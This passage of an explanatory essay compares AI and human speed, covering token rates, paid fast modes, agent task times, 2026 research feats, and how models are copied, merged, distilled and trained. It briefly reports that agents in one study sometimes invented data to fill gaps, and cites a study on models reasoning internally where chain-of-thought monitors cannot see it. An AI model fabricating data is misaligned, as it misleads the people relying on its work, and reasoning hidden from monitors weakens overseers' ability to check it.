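| 1 | 41.8 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 10.4 ms | 0.6 ms | 90 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

This model runs fastest on about 26 GPUs, and adding more would slow it down. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia hardware served a model of this size at about 150 tokens a second, so the formula is roughly right. The formula also implies that larger models are slower even on the best arrangement of GPUs. A model with four times as many weights writes about half as fast, and memory would have to become eight times faster to make up the difference.

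The exchanges are slow mainly because each one takes a minimum time, however little data it carries. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that one standard method takes 30 microseconds to combine even a single byte across eight GPUs. Without such delays, a company could make its model four times faster each time it doubled what it spent per token.

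Nvidia researchers calculated higher limits in *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), using LIMINAL, a model of hardware performance that leaves out software delays. They found that 128 chips with the memory then in use could give one user more than 600 tokens a second from each of three open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. Newer kinds of memory and chip could raise this to between 1,500 and 2,800, even with long texts. To reach 10,000, developers would need smaller models, shorter texts or a way to produce more tokens in parallel. These limits are higher than Erdil's largely because they assume that 128 chips can combine their results in 1.5 microseconds, whereas Erdil's formula allows about 8 microseconds for 26 GPUs.

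Davies and colleagues also show that the last small gain in speed greatly reduces efficiency. If a company slows a 70-billion-weight model from 2,059 tokens a second per user to 1,913, it can serve far more people at once and get nearly thirty times as many tokens for each watt of power.

Some techniques partly avoid the one-token limit. In speculative decoding, a quicker but less accurate program guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI says this can double the speed at no extra cost. Diffusion models start with a block of meaningless text and refine many tokens at once. *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, programmer Willison's running notes on fast models, describes a June 2026 trial of Google's DiffusionGemma that returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second.

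### Speeds on sale in 2026

Leading models run at about 50 tokens a second unless the customer pays for more speed. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Vercel, which passes developers' requests to AI models, lists 47 tokens a second for the model OpenAI released in September 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Faster service has become cheaper. In February 2026 Anthropic began offering a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast and, as Willison noted, cost six times as much. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that by November the company was selling the same speed increase for Claude Fable 5.2 at twice the standard price. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists the same terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers don't always get the full increase, though. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists 84 tokens a second, which is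 1.8 times the standard speed, at twice the price.

Customers of fast modes pay more for every token, so on present hardware language models already seem to be past Hanson's "top cheap" speed.

Customers can also buy much larger increases in speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that ran GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard rate. The service used chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into pieces. Cerebras (2026) says each wafer holds 44 GB of memory beside its arithmetic circuits and can read it at 21 million GB a second, more than 6,000 times the rate of an H100. Each wafer stores some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next wafer.

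At that rate a wafer can read its entire memory in about two microseconds. Even if the model filled fifty wafers, reading the weights would take a tenth of a millisecond per token. At 750 tokens a second, however, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. Most of that time must go to other things, such as moving results around and waiting for one step to finish before starting the next. Removing the memory limit would therefore not make the model thousands of times faster.

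OpenAI has since extended the service to newer models. The Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra runs on Nvidia GPUs at up to eight times the standard speed, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). If the standard speed is the 47 tokens a second that Vercel lists, Ultrafast produces up to about 380. OpenAI also offers Ultrafast for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*.

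Some models are faster still. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens a second from a model with a trillion weights. The model is about ten times as fast as its ordinary version and costs three times as much. Xiaomi reached this speed on widely available GPUs by designing the model and its software together. The highest speed that Willison records is 17,000 tokens a second, from hardware that the company Taalas built to run a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. That model dates from 2024 and has only eight billion weights, which Taalas compressed heavily, so its speed is weak evidence of what a leading model could reach.

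### How this compares with a person

People speak at about 150 words a minute in conversation, or 3.3 tokens a second at three quarters of a word per token. The skilled typist in Zheng and Meister's example types 120 words a minute, or 2.7 tokens a second.

| System | Tokens per second | Compared with speech | Compared with fast typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 14 times | 18 times |
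| GPT-6 Astra, fast | 84 | 25 times | 32 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 times | 280 times |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, UltraSpeed | about 1,000 | 300 times | 375 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas hardware | 17,000 | 5,100 times | 6,400 times |

Capable models are tens or hundreds of times as fast as humans. That is a large advantage, but far smaller than the million-fold or ten-million-fold speed advantage of electronic parts over neurons.

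Comparing individual processing steps gives a similar answer. If a large model has a hundred layers and writes 47 tokens a second, each layer takes about 0.2 milliseconds, around fifty times faster than a neural step of 10 milliseconds. At 750 tokens a second, each layer takes 13 microseconds, which is 750 times faster. A layer and a neural step may not do equal amounts of work, but this comparison doesn't depend on how fast people can speak or type.

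Both measures, like Zheng and Meister's bit rates, leave out how much thinking goes into an answer. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives a short reply.

Models can also do part of their reasoning inside the network, without writing it down. In an OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If a new model can solve a problem in one pass when its predecessor needed 500 tokens of written reasoning, it is much faster at that problem even if it generates tokens at the same rate.

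A model that generates tokens quickly can still take a long time to finish a task. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30% faster than the previous version. Yet O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that it averaged 45 minutes per task on a set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, and took more than four minutes to produce its first token. It wrote 275 million tokens, almost four times as many as the median model. It also got the highest score, so the extra writing may have justified the extra time.

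### Time on whole tasks

Many AI systems now work as agents, in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) estimates how long an agent takes on a programming task by adding up the time spent writing tokens, reading the input, running tools and sending data over the network. A faster token rate reduces only the time spent writing tokens.

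Cerebras gave the same tasks to the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ultrafast writes tokens up to 14 times as fast, but it finished a sample of professional tasks in law, finance and engineering only 5.6 times as fast. It was 6.9 times as fast on difficult exam questions, where the model spends more of its time writing. Cerebras is the vendor and ran the test itself, though it has no reason to understate the gain.

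Amdahl's law can be used to estimate how much more these tasks could gain from faster writing. If the model wrote 14 times as fast, a 5.6-fold gain implies that writing took 88% of the original time and everything else took 12%. Even if writing took no time, the professional tasks would be done less than nine times as fast as they originally were, and the exam questions about thirteen times as fast. Fourteen was the maximum increase in writing speed, so the average was probably lower and the true limits are somewhat higher. Faster tools would raise the limits further, but an agent can't speed up someone else's website or a person's reply to an email.

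Work on an ordinary computer screen is slow for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and succeeded at 72.6% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and succeeded at 65.7%.

Few studies have timed agents and people on the same work, and their results vary widely. For its GDPval benchmark in 2025, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their jobs. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI reported that leading models finished them roughly a hundred times faster, but this counted only the time the models spent running. After including the time for an expert to check the output and redo the work if it was bad, OpenAI estimated that using the best model it timed was less than twice as fast as having an expert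 work alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so experts should have to redo less of the work, but someone still has to check it.

Zora Wang and colleagues, in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), compared 48 people with four agents on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about eight and a half times as fast. But their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to fill gaps. The ratio therefore doesn't compare work of equal quality, and inventing data would have saved the people time too.

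The result can reverse as the time allowed grows. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, which gave agents and 61 human experts the same problems in machine learning research. When each had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts did slightly better, and with a total of 32 hours they scored twice as high. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person but made less use of extra time, so no single number could describe how much faster they were than people. Agents in late 2026 can work productively for much longer, so people overtake them later, and on some tasks may never do so.

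### Four results from 2026

Several recent AI achievements took hours or days where people had spent years. This looks like evidence of very fast thought, but the achievements depended on serial speed and parallel work to very different degrees.

Serial speed seems to have mattered most in a puzzle about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic. The US National Security Agency had supplied "seed" numbers for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal model had found the answer in under half an hour. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 90,000 tokens in that time, which a person would need seven and a half hours to say aloud, so a single copy could have done all the reasoning. But the model's main advantage was that it tried the right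 idea, which was that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. People had failed for years because they followed an agency employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

The attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, probably relied more on parallel work. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. One copy writing 50 tokens a second for 60 hours would produce about 11 million tokens, which would cost some $540 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price. Mythos Preview may have cost several times as much per token, and companies also charge for the text a model reads,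 but the bill still suggests that many copies ran at once. The two years of review are a poor measure of human speed because the reviewers had other work.

The largest projects openly used teams of agents working in parallel. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026 and described the work in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents directed by its staff had taken 24 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

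This kind of work is unusually easy to divide among agents. Mathematicians had already found both proofs, so the intermediate results were largely known in advance. One agent can assume a result is true and build on it while another is still checking it. A mathematician looking for a new proof often can't do this, because the next result to aim for depends on how the last attempt turned out.

If each team had fifty agents and the work divided perfectly, a single agent would have needed about a year and a half for Fermat's Last Theorem and more than three years for the classification. Most of the reduction in calendar time therefore came from the number of agents, but each agent must also have been fast. Georges Gonthier and colleagues took six years, finishing in 2012, to produce a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, which is one part of the classification. The theorem's original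 proof fills 255 pages. Axiom's agents covered 625 pages a day, more than 5,000 times as many as Gonthier's team had averaged. If there were fifty agents, each worked at about a hundred times the pace of Gonthier's whole team. Some of the difference comes from better software, from agents working day and night, and from Gonthier's team having to build a library of basic algebra as it went.

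## Can what one digital mind learns be copied to others?

People can pass on what they know only by teaching it, while the owner of a digital mind can duplicate the file that contains it. The argument's premise about copying relies on this difference, but it conflates four operations that work very differently in practice: duplicating a whole mind, moving a single skill from one mind to another, merging what several copies learned separately, and running a copy at a higher speed. Developers can already duplicate a language model exactly. They can also move and merge skills, usually with some loss. Running a copy faster does not add to what it knows.

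### Copying a whole mind

Sotala compares copying a mind with raising a child, who needs two or three decades to become productive. By his figures, the first 18 years cost an American family between $216,000 and $252,000. A digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) add in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner could delete an outdated mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest version. An improvement made once could therefore reach a whole population of minds.

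A model's weights can be copied exactly because they are a long list of numbers, each stored as a fixed pattern of bits. A copying program reads each bit and writes the same bit elsewhere. A bit has only two possible values, so slight electrical noise doesn't alter it. The program can also catch the rare errors that do occur by comparing short numerical summaries of the two files. Quality therefore doesn't decline when copies are made from other copies.

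Copying a trained model is much faster than training one because the weights have already been found and only need to be transmitted. The model in the earlier example has 70 billion weights, stored in 140 GB. Training it takes about 420 billion operations per token, about three times as many as inference, because the computer has to work out how to change the weights as well as what to predict. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a single H100 calculating at full speed would need 200 years to do them. A network link that carries ten billion bits a second can copy the finished file in under two minutes.

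A company doesn't need a separate copy of the model for each conversation, because one set of weights can serve hundreds of people in a batch. Developers also sometimes store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which makes the copy inexact. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model whose developers did this after training it and then had to train it further to recover what it had lost.

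Owners can also run a copy faster. Shulman and Bostrom believe digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. OpenAI already sells the same model at different speeds. The fast version finishes its work sooner, but it gains knowledge only if somebody uses the extra speed to teach it something.

### How copies learn together

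Bostrom's billion copies would share what they had learned every hour. Copies of a neural network already do something similar during training, and much more often:

1. Every processor starts with the same weights and receives different text.
2. Each processor uses the network to predict the next token throughout its text, and measures how wrong the predictions were.
3. It calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The resulting list of numbers, one for each weight, is the gradient.
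4. The processors exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Each processor makes the same small change to its weights, in the direction that reduces the average error. All the copies are then identical again.

For *n* copies with gradients *g*₁ to *gₙ*, the simplest version of the rule for each weight is

new weight = old weight − step size × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ*) / *n*.

Suppose a weight is 0.50, the step size is 0.1, and three copies calculate gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.2, so every copy lowers the weight to 0.48. The second copy, acting alone, would have raised it to 0.51.

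Averaging loses nothing, because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average error over all the text. A thousand copies that each read one page make the same change as one copy that reads all thousand pages before changing any weights, so they are a single learner whose reading is divided among many processors.

Averaging gradients across more copies makes the result more accurate, but the random part of the error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of text. A hundred times as many copies therefore reduce it about tenfold. The network still has to take many small steps in sequence, however many copies there are.

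Copies can also train for some time without exchanging anything. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of processors each train a copy for 500 steps before combining the changes. The combined model did about as well as one trained by groups that exchanged gradients at every step. But all eight copies were learning the same task, predicting text. Bostrom's copies would be doing different jobs, so their changes might conflict.

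### Hinton's mortal and immortal computers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, considers this kind of sharing a main reason machines may soon be much more intelligent than people. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he distinguishes two ways to build a computer that learns. One is the ordinary digital computer, which keeps its software separate from its hardware. It uses a lot of energy and has to be made very precisely, but the same model can run on any suitable machine. Hinton calls this computation immortal because the model can survive the destruction of the machine it was running on.

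The alternative to digital computation is analogue hardware that uses very little power and exploits the quirks of its own parts. What it learns works only on that device, so the knowledge is lost when the device fails. This is called mortal computation, and it is how the brain works. A younger mortal computer can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful.

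Hinton compares how much information digital minds and people can exchange. In a 2026 interview in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. In one of his lectures, according to a listener's notes titled *Hinton*, he put human speech at about 100 bits a sentence. By these figures, one exchange would carry as much information as ten billion sentences. A person speaking ten sentences a minute without a break would need about 1,900 years to say that many. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, he calls digital minds "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

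These figures measure the size of the message rather than how much the copies learn from it. Suppose a thousand copies each read 3,000 words before an exchange. At six characters a word, including the space, and about one bit of information per character, everything they read contains about 18 million bits. The copies cannot learn more about those texts from a trillion-bit gradient than the texts contain. They could share the same information in a far smaller message by sending one another the texts, but then every copy would have to read everything. Averaging the gradients saves them that work.

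A sentence can also have more effect than its 100 bits suggest, because it builds on what the listener already knows. A driver who hears that a bridge has closed can change a whole day's plans at once, while a network may need many examples before a new fact reliably affects its answers. One author can also reach a million readers. Still, Hinton is right that no group of people can combine years of separate study in one head, something neural network training does routinely.

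Averaging works only if each weight in one copy corresponds to the same weight in every other, which is why Bostrom's caveat about shared formats matters. The emulations of two different people would be immortal in Hinton's sense, since their owners could copy each one exactly. But their synapses would not match, so they would still have to teach each other by talking.

Hinton's second argument doesn't depend on sharing. In CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he says that digital computers can use backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients. It scales to large networks much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. A better method for analogue machines would remove that advantage, but they still couldn't average their weights.

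### Moving one skill

Sotala thought that if skills could be separated from the rest of a mind, digital minds could package them as modules and share them. In the most extreme case, which he took from a 2004 paper by Bostrom, a population would outsource its skills to a few modules and each member would learn very little for itself.

The nearest thing to such a module today is a small set of add-on weights. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A developer leaves a large table of weights *W* unchanged and trains two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

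adapted weights = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many. In one test, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for a customised version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. Anyone with the same base model can load such a file and later remove it.

But the add-on is a set of corrections to one model. It relies on everything the base model can already do and is useless in a model with different weights, so it can transfer a skill only between minds that are already almost identical.

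Distillation can cross that gap because it uses a model's outputs rather than its weights. A "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" network gives to each possible answer. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teacher given a picture of a dog might assign a probability of 0.9 to "dog", 0.06 to "wolf", 0.02 to "fox" and 0.0001 to "cat". The student learns from these numbers that the animal looks more like a wolf than a cat, which the answer "dog" alone would not have shown. Hinton describes this kind of imitation as the only option for mortal computers, though digital ones can do it much faster.

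Developers now use distillation to combine several specialised models in one. They train separate copies of a base model in different subjects, then have a student model write its own answers while the specialist in each subject supplies its probabilities for every token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made this way from twelve specialists. Its developers explain that if the student only studied the specialists' finished answers, its own mistakes would put it in situations those answers never covered. They also say the method aims to match the specialists rather than surpass them.

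The teachers are usually similar. MNN-Pocket's four specialists shared a base model, an architecture and a vocabulary. A shared vocabulary is especially convenient because the student's and teacher's probabilities then refer to the same tokens. Distillation between unlike models is possible, but it loses some of the detail in those probabilities or needs a way to translate between vocabularies.

### Merging models that learned separately

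Developers can also combine specialists by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. They subtract the base model's weights from each specialist's to find what its training changed, then add some or all of each change back to the base:

merged weights = base weights + *a*₁ × change₁ + *a*₂ × change₂ + …

The specialists must normally share a base model. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, explain that merging models from different bases first requires matching up their neurons. Two networks might both recognise French but use different neurons to do it, and averaging neurons that do unrelated jobs can destroy both abilities.

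Even when specialists share a base, merging them can let one specialist's changes damage another's skill. In *Learning Not To Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how developers train specialists. Training in mathematics rewards better mathematics but doesn't limit how the changes affect other skills, such as translation. Their method restricts each specialist's changes to its own subject before the merge, and it improved on the best existing language-model merges by up to 2.9%.

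In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) reduced the damage with a more careful calculation. They had a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist solve 256 problems each, and kept the good answers. Each specialist then reread its own answers while a program recorded the inputs to every layer. For each layer, the program calculated the weights that came closest to reproducing each specialist's outputs on its own answers. This took a few GPU-hours per specialist.

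Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merged five models that work with images and text, then improved the result with a short period of distillation. *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compares several ways to merge five small language models. The table shows the average score when each specialist takes only the tests in its own subject, followed by the combined model's score on all of them:

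| Models combined | Method | Specialists | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five image-and-text models | Equal share of each | 70.9 | 67.6 |
| The same five | Equal share, then distillation | 70.9 | 69.8 |
| Five small language models | Plain averaging | 48.5 | 33.3 |
| The same five | Best single merged model | 48.5 | 45.4 |
| The same five | Extra parts selected for each task | 48.5 | 47.6 |
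| Mathematics and programming | Layer-by-layer calculation | 62.8 | 61.1 |

The best methods keep most of the specialists' abilities, though the totals slightly overstate how much is kept because the base models already had some ability. Chang and colleagues' base model scored 58.1 before any specialist training, so the simple merge kept about three quarters of what that training had added. Losses on hard problems are also larger than the average losses. Yang and colleagues' combined model scored 38.3% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, while the mathematics specialist scored 43.3%.

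These developers had planned their specialists to complement one another. Hitit and colleagues instead took four base models and twelve public variants of each, which different people had trained for different purposes. This is closer to what would happen if many copies of a model each learned whatever their work required. Only the oldest and simplest merging method reliably beat both the base model and the individual variants, generally by less than 1%. Merging more variants would probably add little. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the gains fall roughly as 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of models merged, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

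Bostrom's billion copies could therefore pool their learning if they started with the same weights, shared their weight changes often and learned compatible things. If they worked separately for a long time, present methods would recover only part of what they had learned.

### Do models learn from use?

Most language models in commercial use do not change their weights as they work. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, said in a speech that most machine learning today transfers human knowledge to "static, non-learning AI", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). He expects continual learning to be central to the next era of AI.

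Models do benefit from experience in less direct ways. An agent can use whatever is in its current conversation, and many products save notes that a program adds to later conversations. Thousands of copies can read the same notes, which is close to Bostrom's literal description of synchronised databases. But the model has to process the notes again each time, and they hold only what someone has put into words. A customer's preference for short answers is therefore easier to share this way than a programmer's sense of which designs cause trouble later.

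Companies also collect records of use and train later versions on them, so what users teach a model may reach every copy months later. The delay can be much shorter for a model with a narrow job. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company behind the code editor Cursor described a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It retrained the model on people's decisions to accept or ignore its suggestions, and released new versions several times a day.

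A company has good reasons not to let a general model learn continuously. One customer's private information might turn up in another's answers, malicious users could teach it harmful behaviour, and safety tests of last week's weights might not apply to this week's. Continuous learning also faces a technical obstacle called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses some of what it knew when it learns something new. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly lost the sums it had learned first.

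An even smaller network shows why. It multiplies two inputs by the weights *a* and *b*, then adds the results. Its first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and training from zero gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Its second task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on this task raises *a* to 3 but doesn't change *b*, because *b* is multiplied by 0. The network now answers 4 on its first task. Setting *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would have satisfied both tasks, but nothing in the new examples indicates that *b* should change.

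Chang and colleagues' results suggest that large models can forget in the same way. Their base model scored 51.3 on finding the right place to click on a screen, while the specialist they trained only in science and mathematics scored 15.9. Forgetting isn't inevitable, though. Yang and colleagues' mathematics specialist scored 71.3% on a programming test, compared with 45.7% for its base model, presumably because mathematics and programming require some of the same reasoning.

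The usual remedy is to mix old material with the new. Another is distillation, with the earlier version of the network as the teacher. *Continual Learning* (2020) explains that the new version learns its task while matching the old version's outputs on earlier tasks, and that developers generally need to keep some data from every earlier task to do this. A company that has its original training data can use these methods when it prepares a new version, but they are much less convenient for a model that is supposed to learn from each conversation as it happens.

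### What more copies do not add

In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of identical copies with a shared goal, to avoid many of the conflicts that make human organisations inefficient. Sotala thinks copies would also misunderstand one another less than people would, because they attach the same meanings to words.

Extra copies can do more work in parallel, but they do not speed up steps that must be done in sequence. Sotala notes that human organisations face the same limit when they hire more people. Adding researchers to a field also has diminishing returns for other reasons.

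Identical copies also have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If 101 copies made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. But if every copy fails on the same 40% of the questions, the vote is right only 60% of the time, and the copies' agreement may make the wrong answers look more trustworthy.

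Real models are between these cases, because a program usually picks their tokens partly at random. Yang and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. Their combined model solved a geometry problem about the height of a cave in three attempts out of four, so a vote among several copies would probably have got it right. Their programming specialist, asked for a program that recognises numbers with alternating digits, such as 1212121, failed all four times. One attempt only checked whether the number read the same backwards, which is also true of 1991. The other three passed the basic tests but failed more thorough ones.

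The combined model passed every test on that programming task, which suggests that a differently trained model can be more useful than another copy of the same one. An owner who wants copies to catch each other's mistakes therefore has a reason to let them learn different things, even though this makes what they learn harder to merge.

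## How much has humanity written, and how fast can a machine read it?

Language models learn most of what they know from text, so the amount of text in existence limits what they can gain by reading. The public web holds several hundred trillion tokens. Developers now train a model on 10 to 36 trillion tokens within a few months, which is thousands of human lifetimes of reading, by having thousands of chips process different passages at once.

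### The stock of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the public web has about 300 trillion tokens of text worth training on, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

They began with the number of pages in Google's index. They chose 100 words, from very common to rare, and compared the number of results Google gives for each with how often it appears in a large sample of web pages. If one sampled page in a thousand contains a word, and Google finds it on 250 million pages, the index has about 250 billion pages. That was in fact the median answer, though the plausible range runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

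250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues give a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, after allowing for the uncertainty in each input. A separate estimate, based on the number of internet users and how much each one writes, is 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach.

Much of this text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use between 10% and 40% of the web, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They then raise the total because a model can learn from the same text more than once, though it learns less each time. If a quarter of the 510 trillion tokens are usable, only about 130 trillion of the 300 trillion are distinct, and the rest come from rereading.

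The result depends heavily on what counts as worth reading. In 2022 the same researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens, because they assumed that about half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections. Growth since 2024 matters much less, because Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by at most 10% a year, which would make it at most about a fifth larger by late 2026.

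### Books, archives and private messages

Books make up a small share of the total. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books, and by 2019 it had scanned more than 40 million of them. In one sample, Villalobos and colleagues found that books averaged about 140,000 tokens. At that length, all 130 million would contain about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the 300 trillion.

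Nobody knows how much text remains in undigitised archives. The US National Archives alone holds more than ten billion pages of paper records, most of which it has not scanned. At 300 words a page, ten billion pages would contain about 4 trillion tokens. For many languages and periods, the digital record is tiny. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish text from before 1918, about as much as one very dedicated person could read in a lifetime. A common rule of thumb calls for about twenty tokens of training text per weight, so the collection is enough to train a model of about 350 million weights.

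Private text is a far larger source. Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and the average message in one sample had 5.66 words. That comes to about 260 trillion tokens a year at 0.8 words per token, the ratio Villalobos and colleagues use. (Their own figure is 165 trillion because they multiplied by 0.8 instead of dividing.) They also assume that a tenth of all emails are unique and contain 50 words each, which would add 625 trillion tokens a year. But most of this text is small talk and routine business, competing companies each hold part of it, and training on it would seriously violate people's privacy.

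### A training set in human lifetimes

Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, according to a review of 190 studies that the psychologist Marc Brysbaert published in 2019. Someone who read at that speed for eight hours a day, every day for 60 years, would cover

238 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 60 ≈ 2.5 billion words,

or about 3.3 billion tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is therefore about 4,500 lifetimes of reading. The leading American companies seldom disclose the size of their training sets, but many developers of open models do:

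| Model | Training tokens | Reading lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 | 10.5 trillion | 3,100 |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 3,700 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 4,600 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.6 trillion | 4,700 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | more than 20 trillion | more than 6,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 9,900 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 10,800 |

The figures for Kimi K2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which lists what developers have reported. The Nemotron 3.5 figure comes from Nvidia. The others come from the developers' own reports: *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

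These counts are not strictly comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion by the other methods its developers tried. The models' training data also overlaps. About 70% of Motif 3's training text came from the Nemotron collections.

Other models generated some of the training text, so it isn't part of the human record. The American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, and VentureBeat reports that more than 8 trillion of them were synthetic. For such a model, the number of reading lifetimes overstates how much human writing it was trained on.

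### Where the reading speed comes from

A model that processes 15 trillion tokens in 90 days reads about 1.9 million tokens a second. A person reading 238 words a minute reads 5.3 tokens a second, so the model is about 365,000 times faster. Some training runs are faster than this. Trinity Large's took 33 days, according to VentureBeat, which works out to about 6 million tokens a second, or more than a million times the human pace.

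Most of this speed comes from the number of chips. Training the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples takes 420 billion operations per token, so an H100 working at full speed could process about 2,400 tokens a second. Chips often reach only about 40% of full speed during training, or 950 tokens a second, so reaching 1.9 million tokens a second would take about 2,000 chips. Each chip also works on many tokens at once, rather than reading the 950 one after another.

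The number of times the weights change better shows how fast a model learns in sequence. The larger of the two models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* changed its weights two million times. At first, it read 4.2 million tokens before each change, about as much text as thirty books, in roughly a thousand separate passages. Its weights stayed the same until it had processed the whole batch, so what it learned from one passage could not help it with the others. If the run had lasted 90 days, the weights would have changed about once every four seconds, the time a person takes to read about fifteen words.

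A person who reads thirty books one after another can use what they learned from the first to understand the second. A model in training can build on earlier text in this way only from one batch to the next, so training on 4,500 lifetimes of text is not equivalent to 4,500 lifetimes of study. How much the model retains from each passage is a separate question.

### How a finished model reads a document

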